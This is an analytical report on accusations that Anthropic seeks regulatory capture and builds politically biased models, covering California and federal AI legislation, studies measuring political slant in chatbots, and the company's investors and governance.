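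This episode counts against Sacks's accusation, because a company that hoped to control a gatekeeping agency would have little reason to ask a state not to create one. Anthropic's requests look more like a business's ordinary efforts to limit its own obligations. Some AI safety advocates complained about the requests at the time because Anthropic opposed enforcement before harm occurred, even though it was warning that catastrophic risks could arrive within one to three years.

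Researchers who study corporate influence often worry more about rules that are too weak than too strict. For "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. They were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The experts most often named agenda-setting, the power to decide what lawmakers discuss, as the means of influence. By this standard, Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 deserves as much suspicion as its later support for regulation.

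SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was milder and created no new regulator for AI. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish safety information when they release a new model, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company to do so publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could accept the new rules.

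The law's main duties apply only to developers whose annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million. Amodei wrote in his October 2025 statement that Anthropic supported exempting smaller developers to protect start-ups, and that it had proposed an early version of the exemption. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* described the threshold as based on profit instead of revenue. A profit threshold might have exempted Anthropic, which was losing money.

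Amodei has since written that SB 53 exempts smaller companies "completely", which is an overstatement. The law requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The fines apply only to the large developers. Few companies can afford that much computing without large revenue, so the smaller companies affected are a handful of well-funded start-ups.

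The better argument for capture concerns competitors of Anthropic's own size. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) said the bill would legally require practices that the company and other leading developers already followed. A law that copies what a company already does costs that company almost nothing, while a competitor that does less must catch up. Anthropic's stated reason for wanting the requirements was that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Either that concern or a wish to burden competitors would lead to the same endorsement. But a burden on Meta or xAI would not support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was damaging the "startup ecosystem", and if the large developers already followed these practices, none of them had much catching up to do.

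### From disclosure to a power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stronger rules. Until then it had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risks were now plain enough to justify binding rules, citing the ability of the company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in computer systems. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of human control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

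His account of the change partly supports his critics. He said he had asked only for disclosure before because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. That is a reasonable explanation, but he also wrote that disclosure and similar measures were "not enough" and had "felt like all that was possible". A sceptic can fairly read this as an admission that Anthropic always expected to ask for more.

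*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is one-tenth of SB 53's, and the spending test could cover a company with hardly any sales. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

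Critics had predicted this, because a regulator or legislature can lower a threshold once it exists, and the company that helped to write the exemption need not defend it. Anthropic's explanation is that developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would miss some of them. That is a good reason to revise the threshold if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but it also means that no start-up can count on the exemption lasting. Anthropic had already called SB 53's computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

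The framework includes protections against abuse by the agency. Anthropic suggested that officials might have to go to court before blocking a model, could act only on listed violations, and must treat equally capable models alike. It also said that lawmakers could start with lighter options than blocking. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft that Anthropic had prepared for Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under a standard that high, the government could not block most commercial models, but every covered developer would still have to pay for tests to show whether its models met the standard.

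Anthropic also qualified its preference for one federal standard. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was asking Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. Amodei's proposals of 30 November went further, letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet. This weakens one of his defences against Sacks, because complying with fifty sets of rules is itself a fixed cost, and a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay the lawyers needed to do it.

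### The exchange of August 2026

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, that several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked someone on X for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story because it matched Amodei's public message. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself.

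In a long reply on X, preserved by the Code/X Archive, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely without any. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect weak people better than a mob does. He said Anthropic had tried to design rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, citing the California exemptions and its proposal for lighter tests on models behind the frontier. He also supported slowing the very best models while letting others catch up. He called the company "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and said it had objected that the threshold was too low.

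He argued that AI concentrates power anyway, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing. He thought publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would help only a little, since people still need chips to run it. This argument is not enough to rebut the charge, because if the technology already favours a few companies, a rule that adds to their advantage does more harm than it would in an open market. His case therefore depends on whether the tests for smaller developers are in fact lighter.

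Sacks objected mainly to delay. He said a federal testing body would be a "DMV for AI", where models would queue for release while China moved ahead. He was attacking a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) gives his argument at length. Sacks considered the word "self-regulatory" a cover for an agency that would answer to the government and approve models in advance. He also called the plan a repackaged version of what Amodei had "always wanted", an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to approve a medicine.

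Anthropic's lobbying against a new agency in California makes "always" hard to defend, at least as a description of its public requests. Sacks's view had also changed. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that he said in July that the FINRA idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Amodei said he supported the administration's reported approach, subject to seeing the details. A month after his July remarks, Sacks called voluntary standards a "Trojan horse" that would eventually become compulsory, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

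His worry about delay is still reasonable. A start-up with one product and a year's cash might not survive a wait for approval, although the market leader would lose the most money in sales. Kahn answered Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, even though big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison fits disclosure and inspection rules better than approval before release, since a restaurant does not need a permit for each new dish.

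Sacks changed his argument in September, after Amodei published an essay urging the leading developers to slow down together. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his response, in which he told them to "go ahead". He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace, so they could slow down without a new law or relief from competition rules. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture. Insisting on regulation would not clearly show this, because two companies that slow down alone may lose their lead to a less careful competitor, and companies that agree on a common pace may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop such agreements.

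Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Townhall's economic argument for liability is that an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, while the damages a company might owe grow with the harm its product does. The worked example above supports the point about audits. But liability compensates for harm only after it happens, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. In 2024 Anthropic itself argued for relying more on liability, so Sacks's position is close to the company's old one.

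However, he was wrong to suggest that Anthropic wanted an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The company had proposed in June that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity from lawsuits. Amodei repeated this in November, InfoCom reported.

### Critics outside the party quarrel

People with no stake in Trump's politics have made the capture charge too. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and frequent critic of Trump who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In October 2023 he accused Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, and a Democratic senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told him that people seeking regulatory capture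 were playing him and using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest in the outcome too, since Meta had released its leading models openly, but he also sincerely doubts that current language models are as dangerous as Anthropic fears.

His concern about open models points to a real problem in the design of safety rules. A rule could treat every developer identically and still be impossible for some of them to follow. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could in extreme cases order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can obey within hours, but one that has published its weights cannot, because other people have copies.

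Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state government relations, told WIRED that the company had not targeted open models in any state law it had endorsed, and that a model's capabilities mattered more than how its developer built it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights. Neither statement explains how an open developer would withdraw a dangerous model. If nobody can, Anthropic has a safety argument for testing open models especially carefully before release. It also has a commercial interest in that policy, since a business that can run a free model has less reason to buy Claude.

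Some researchers saw this interest behind Anthropic's accusation in June 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba had extracted information from Claude to build its own AI tools. According to WIRED, they suspected that Anthropic's real aim was a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which thousands of American businesses use. Their suspicion does not show that the accusation is false, since it could be both true and commercially useful.

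Maxwell Zeff, who wrote the WIRED piece, also questioned whether the exemptions protect every competitor that matters. Fernandez found it hard to imagine a start-up with $500 million in revenue. Zeff replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and might reach the thresholds soon. He thought Anthropic would do better to defend the rules by arguing that any company able to build a dangerous model should meet the same standards. That is a sound argument for the rules, but Anthropic could not make it and still claim that they exempt all challengers. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a legal scholar's assessment of an earlier Amodei essay, also raised the possible harm to smaller firms.

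Zeff also noticed that voters complain more often about jobs, data centres and the effect of chatbots on children than about catastrophes. Anthropic has published proposals on job losses, but neither it nor its rivals have campaigned for state laws on these subjects with comparable energy. This resembles what Wei's experts feared, that industry influence would tilt regulation towards some goals and away from others. The emphasis does not prove a commercial plan, because Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophe before they had a product to sell, but it does show how much a company can affect what legislators spend their time on.

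Another common complaint is that warnings about a product's power also advertise it. A bank that hears Claude can find flaws in almost any software may decide it needs Claude. Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) reported that a security expert dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own AI as "pure hype". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei anticipated accusations of using fear as marketing and of trying to lock in the company's dominance.

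The same warnings also hurt the company. Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to the data centres the industry needs. Amodei instead blamed a lack of trust in AI companies, which had yet to deliver on their promises. The warnings might attract corporate customers and investors while frightening the wider public, so both complaints could be partly right. Neither is much evidence of whether the dangers are real, which is better settled by testing the models.

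### Intent, effect and risk

There is little evidence that Anthropic intends regulatory capture. Baker's story would have been direct evidence of a wish for monopoly, but it was hearsay and he backed away from it. Anthropic's conduct is more informative. It proposed an exemption that helps small competitors, and in November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the legislation he proposed that day, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

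Such a wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they gain most from using their models in research. InfoCom reported that Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, much shorter than the one it wanted in law. These steps make it less likely that Anthropic's only aim was to burden rivals. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for care might have been valuable then. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and people inside the company may not know either.

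The November proposals have also had little support in either party so far. This suggests that Anthropic has not captured its regulators, but it is little evidence of whether the company wanted to. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a conservative account, described a cold reception outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought that slowing AI down was too weak and called for a ban on systems too powerful for people to control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expected legislation to become more likely once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

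Researchers could in principle measure the effect of SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, by looking for developers that moved, closed or gave up training large models because of the law, and by comparing what companies of different sizes spent on complying. But the law covers so few companies, and has been in force for so short a time (less than a year), that researchers would find it hard to separate its effect from that of the cost of chips, even in a careful study. The law's requirements suggest that its effect on start-ups is small. Anthropic's federal proposals have had no legal effect because Congress has not passed them.

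Critics have their strongest case on the risk of capture, because they can examine how a testing regime might develop. Testing does not have to become licensing. A Senate bill by Mark Warner, described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would force developers to give the government access to their most powerful models, but not to get its approval before releasing them. In practice, though, testing can easily become licensing. The Trump administration's scheme, under which developers may offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, is voluntary, but the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary in name only. If so, licensing began under a president who opposes strict regulation.

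Much would also depend on who writes the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for regulation, noted that the plan relied on measurements, thresholds and assessors that mostly did not exist yet. Anthropic concedes a similar gap in its own plan, since independent evaluation is still immature. Until others build that expertise, regulators will have to rely on the companies they regulate for much of it. Anthropic proposed some safeguards, including paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. These would matter most if Sacks is right to doubt that the existing evaluators are independent of Anthropic.

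The administration's scheme already gives the largest developers an advantage of this kind. SmarterX, a company that provides AI training, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had until 1 August 2026 to submit edits to the White House draft. The White House settled the rules early that month and did not publish them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers complained about the secrecy.

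## Is there evidence that Anthropic or its models are "woke"?

Claude leans somewhat to the left on disputed political questions, but so do most competing models, and some lean further. There is much less evidence that Anthropic wants to force progressive content on AI systems through state law. It has endorsed state laws on catastrophic risks, while the laws its critics object to are about discrimination.

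Critics use "woke" for both claims, and occasionally in other disputes. When Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February 2026, the dispute was about military use of Claude and had little to do with how Claude answers political questions.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

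The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only what the government buys. Agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, only if its developer followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy first and indicates uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not distort its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

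The word "intentionally" narrows that last rule considerably, since a model may pick up a political lean from its training text without anyone planning it. A vendor can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing how it guides the model, for example by publishing the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic already publishes the prompt for its Claude app.

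The two principles can conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI in AI, but a truthful answer about hiring research may have to discuss both. The order gives three examples of biased systems without naming a company. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in 2024.

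On 11 December 2025, three weeks after its 120-day deadline, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies on how to apply the order. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. New contracts must make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can drop a vendor that refuses to fix a problem. The order lets the agency charge that vendor for removing the system.

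Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A Department of Energy (2026) letter on the two principles is dated 8 May. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It sets no test or passing score for models, so an agency that wants to know whether Claude is neutral must choose among several measures of political slant, which give quite different results.

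### Two outside studies from 2025

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) compared 20 chat models in four ways. He measured whether each model's writing was closer to the speech of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favoured, such as "balanced budget". He had another AI model judge whether the chat models' policy recommendations were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and how warmly the chat models wrote about 290 public figures. Finally, he gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each.

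To combine the results, Rozado turned each one into a z-score:

z = (model's result − average of all models) / standard deviation

This puts measurements with different units on one scale, and he averaged the four scores for each model. All 20 models leaned left. Ranked from least to most biased, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth, Claude 3 Opus eighth and Claude 3 Haiku 13th. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 17th and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th, while a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was second.

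Amodei cited this study in his October 2025 statement to argue that Claude was less biased than most major competitors. That is a fair reading for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less so for Haiku. Rozado warned that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. He also suspected that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make any fluent model sound more Democratic than it is, though this matters less for comparing models.

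The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

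*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), written for Stanford's business school, reported that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Anthropic ranked no higher than third, so the study gives little reason to single it out.

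This method avoids using one AI to judge another, but it measures only how answers look to readers. Hall acknowledged that an answer people see as neutral may be wrong, and that they may see a correct answer as biased. For instance, readers may rate an accurate answer as biased because it reports a well-established finding that one party dislikes. The researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

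Hall and his colleagues repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that this time Grok seemed the most left-wing, and that Gemini was the only major model that did not lean noticeably left. These results give little support to people who blame Anthropic in particular. Hall disclosed that he is paid to advise Meta and the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz on unrelated matters.

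### Anthropic's own test

In November 2025, a month after Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting "Woke AI", the company published a test of political even-handedness. The tester makes the same request from each side, for example by asking for the case for Democratic healthcare policy and then for the Republican case. A grader compares the two answers for depth, evidence and willingness to help. A model scores low if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

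Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and Grok 4 at 96. GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent of requests, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent.

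Anthropic had a stake in the result, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, as the grader. Hall objected to both Anthropic and OpenAI using their own models as graders. A model with a political bias may fail to detect that bias in an answer, and he had found that AI graders' judgments of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans.

Anthropic did check its grader against GPT-5. The two agreed on 92 per cent of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a vague answer that Claude marked down. Agreement between two AI models does not fully answer Hall's objection, since both may miss the same bias. But Anthropic published its prompts and code, so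 others can repeat the test, and its own models did not come first.

The comparison was also uneven because Claude had its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. This may have widened Claude's lead over GPT-5, though Gemini still scored higher than Claude.

A larger problem is that the test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask. A model could write equally good speeches for both parties and still favour one when a user with no stated politics asks what the country should do.

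### Newer tests from 2026

Schaul (2026) tested such default answers in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation published in June. He asked six models the 30 questions from the Stanford study and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. He then sorted the answers by whether they gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and arguments from both sides in the other 57 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The table shows the Post's results beside Anthropic's, but the two tests used different versions of the models.

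| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-wing arguments in Schaul's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| Gab | Not tested | 50% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |
| Meta | 66% | Not tested |

The four developers included in both tests rank in the same order, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's result came only from how it graded the answers. The gap between Claude and Grok in the Post's test was one answer out of 30. Gab, a right-wing social network, built its model on what it calls conservative principles, but the model gave one-sided left-wing answers more often than Claude did.

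Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the experiment and supports this objection. It reports that Claude gave only left-wing arguments in 38 per cent of answers under the Post's conditions, 16.7 per cent without the word limit, and 9.3 per cent without any of the Post's instructions.

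The post's author then removed questions on which few people in one party held the position attributed to it. For example, The Post had asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and had counted "yes" as the right-wing answer. Claude gave both sides in all its answers to the remaining questions.

But a reader of the post pointed out that answers can give both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy. On a stricter measure, 29.5 per cent of Claude's answers showed some preference for the left, against 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's. AI models, including one of Anthropic's, also did most of this scoring, and the author openly opposes Trump's campaign against "woke AI". The repeat is still good evidence that the Post's short answers exaggerated Claude's lean, but it is not good evidence that Claude has no lean.

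Tone is harder to measure. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) compared how models write about matched subjects such as Obama and Reagan. It looked for bias that a reader would miss in any single answer, such as adding caveats only to criticism of one side. In the paper's example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a general attack on Islam but wrote a long one on Christianity.

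Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, the kind of non-profit that Krishnan accused of belonging to the left. They scored models from 0 to 100 per cent for consistency of tone. The highest score among leading models was 47.4, for a version of Grok, while another version of Grok scored 25.2. These scores are far lower than the ones Anthropic reported for even-handedness, because the researchers penalised differences in wording that don't always count against a model on Anthropic's measure. A low score shows unequal treatment, but not necessarily in favour of the left.

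The newest independent measurement, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, published in September 2026, compared six models on proposals from Sweden's election campaign. Claude's positions had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the other models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gemini's average was also 0.82, and Grok's was 0.63. For example, Grok opposed a third legal gender, while the other five on average supported one. The same five also leaned towards repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, which is the position of two right-wing parties, so their shared views were not uniformly progressive.

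These figures show that Claude resembles its competitors, but they don't measure how far left the group as a whole is. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of two online encyclopaedias, draws on earlier research to describe Claude as "representative" of a left-of-centre tendency in most leading models. Critics can reasonably say that Claude leans left, but they would be wrong to call this unique to Anthropic.

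### Did Anthropic intend the lean?

The political lean of AI models seems to begin before developers train them to talk to users. Rozado found a mild left-wing lean in models that had only learned to predict internet text, although their rambling answers made it hard to measure. The lean was stronger in finished chat models. He thought the later training might have increased it unintentionally, because the people who rate a model's answers bring their own assumptions or guess at what their employer wants.

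The LessWrong post suggests two other causes. Most AI developers are in the San Francisco area, where their staff may mistake a liberal position for a neutral one. Companies also train models hard to avoid bigotry, and because bigoted text online often appears beside ordinary conservative opinions, a model may learn to avoid both. The author considers these explanations likely but has not tested them.

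Grok and Gab's model are the best evidence against a deliberate plan to make Claude lean left. Their owners dislike progressive politics and still released models that gave more left-wing arguments than right-wing ones in the Post's test. If xAI could not easily remove the lean, the same lean in Claude is poor evidence that Anthropic put it there. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This is the company's own account, but it fits the test results better than the claim that Anthropic meant to promote progressive views.

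Developers do have some control, however. Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers to the Post. Grok took an exclusively right-wing position on transgender rights that matched Musk's own, which led The Decoder to suspect that someone had adjusted it. Anthropic could probably make Claude more neutral, and critics can fairly blame the company for some of the remaining lean.

More neutrality would not always be better. Gemini was the only model to give the Post an argument for conquering territory, and in 2024 it gave no verdict on whether Hitler had harmed society more than Musk's jokes on social media had. Anthropic has to decide which questions deserve a two-sided answer, and people will disagree about some of those decisions for political reasons.

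### The argument about blue states

Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic was bringing in "Woke AI" through Democratic-led states, depends on laws against algorithmic discrimination. The argument is that if a state makes companies liable when an AI system disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, developers will protect themselves by adjusting their models to produce more equal results, since they cannot foresee every use. A separate model for each state would be expensive, so users everywhere would get the adjusted one.

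Colorado's 2024 law is the main example. As first enacted, it required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, so it was not yet in force when Sacks made his argument.

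The word "impact" gives the argument its force. Suppose a program screens job applications without considering sex, and passes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Its developer might have to justify the difference, and might find it safer to change the scoring. Trump made this objection in an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, the day his budget office issued its guidance on neutrality. He warned that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the law, complained that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent.

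Texas's 2025 AI law also forbids discrimination but, unlike Colorado's, only where someone intended it, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. A state can therefore ban discrimination by AI without creating the incentive that worries Sacks. Liability for unequal results, which Colorado's law includes, has been recognised in American employment law since 1971.

The argument is much weaker when applied to what a chatbot says about politics than to hiring software. Colorado's law covered "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. It generally exempted chatbots that only give information and answer questions, provided their usage policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. A critic could fairly object to a state encouraging such a vague rule about speech. But the law did not require a chatbot to take progressive positions on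 gender or race, and a developer could change how a program scores job applicants without changing what it says about affirmative action.

Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget lets federal agencies ask a vendor which changes it made to a model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. This gives them one way to check for the effect Sacks predicted. If asked, a developer that had altered its model for Colorado would have to tell the agency or give a false answer in a federal purchase.

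Anthropic's connection to these laws is indirect. SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws the company supported, is about safety disclosure. It does not define algorithmic discrimination or dictate what a model says about any political subject. Anthropic is not known to have endorsed Colorado's law. Sacks groups these laws together because Democratic legislatures passed them. Illinois also restricts discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, but Anthropic's support for the state's safety disclosure law does not imply support for those restrictions.

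Anthropic helped Colorado's law survive by opposing the moratorium on state laws. In June 2026 it asked Congress to leave state rules alone until Congress passes a strong law on catastrophic risk. That could have a similar effect, because a broad ban on state rules, including those on discrimination, would have to wait for an agreement on a different subject. Republicans who dislike Colorado's law have a real reason to object, even if Anthropic's only motive was safety.

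## What do the ties to donors, effective altruism and former officials show?

Most of the ties Anthropic's accusers describe are real. Much of the company's early money came from people who were close to effective altruism or give heavily to Democrats, and several of its policy staff worked for Democratic administrations. But there is little evidence that these people steer the company, and the statistic critics quote most often mainly measures donations by a few rich investors.

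### Investors, family and the trust

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to AI safety groups, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and a longtime Democratic donor, also invested early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

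Moskovitz links Anthropic to the AI safety non-profits because he also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, puts those grants at $3.9 billion across all causes. AI safety groups received part of this, including about $5 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2022.

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when Dario Amodei worked there. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, disclosed in its notice of the grant that Amodei was one of its technical advisers, that he shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela later married. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Karnofsky, who had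 by then left Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. His wife and brother-in-law run the company.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once the best-known donor in effective altruism, invested $500 million in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner dates the investment to 2021, though Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Amodei has said he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and gave him non-voting shares.

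FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the company's stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi state fund. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* points instead to the Ford Foundation, which funds left-of-centre causes and bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024. That is a tiny holding in a company that investors now value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

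Reid Hoffman, another Democratic donor, is linked to Anthropic through his venture firm, Greylock. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board in May 2025 after giving more than $20 million to Democrats. As a director, he votes on how the company is run, so he is the best placed of the donors on these lists to influence it.

Outside investors have much less power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that after the sale the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Outside investors could not outvote the founders or the trust, whatever their politics.

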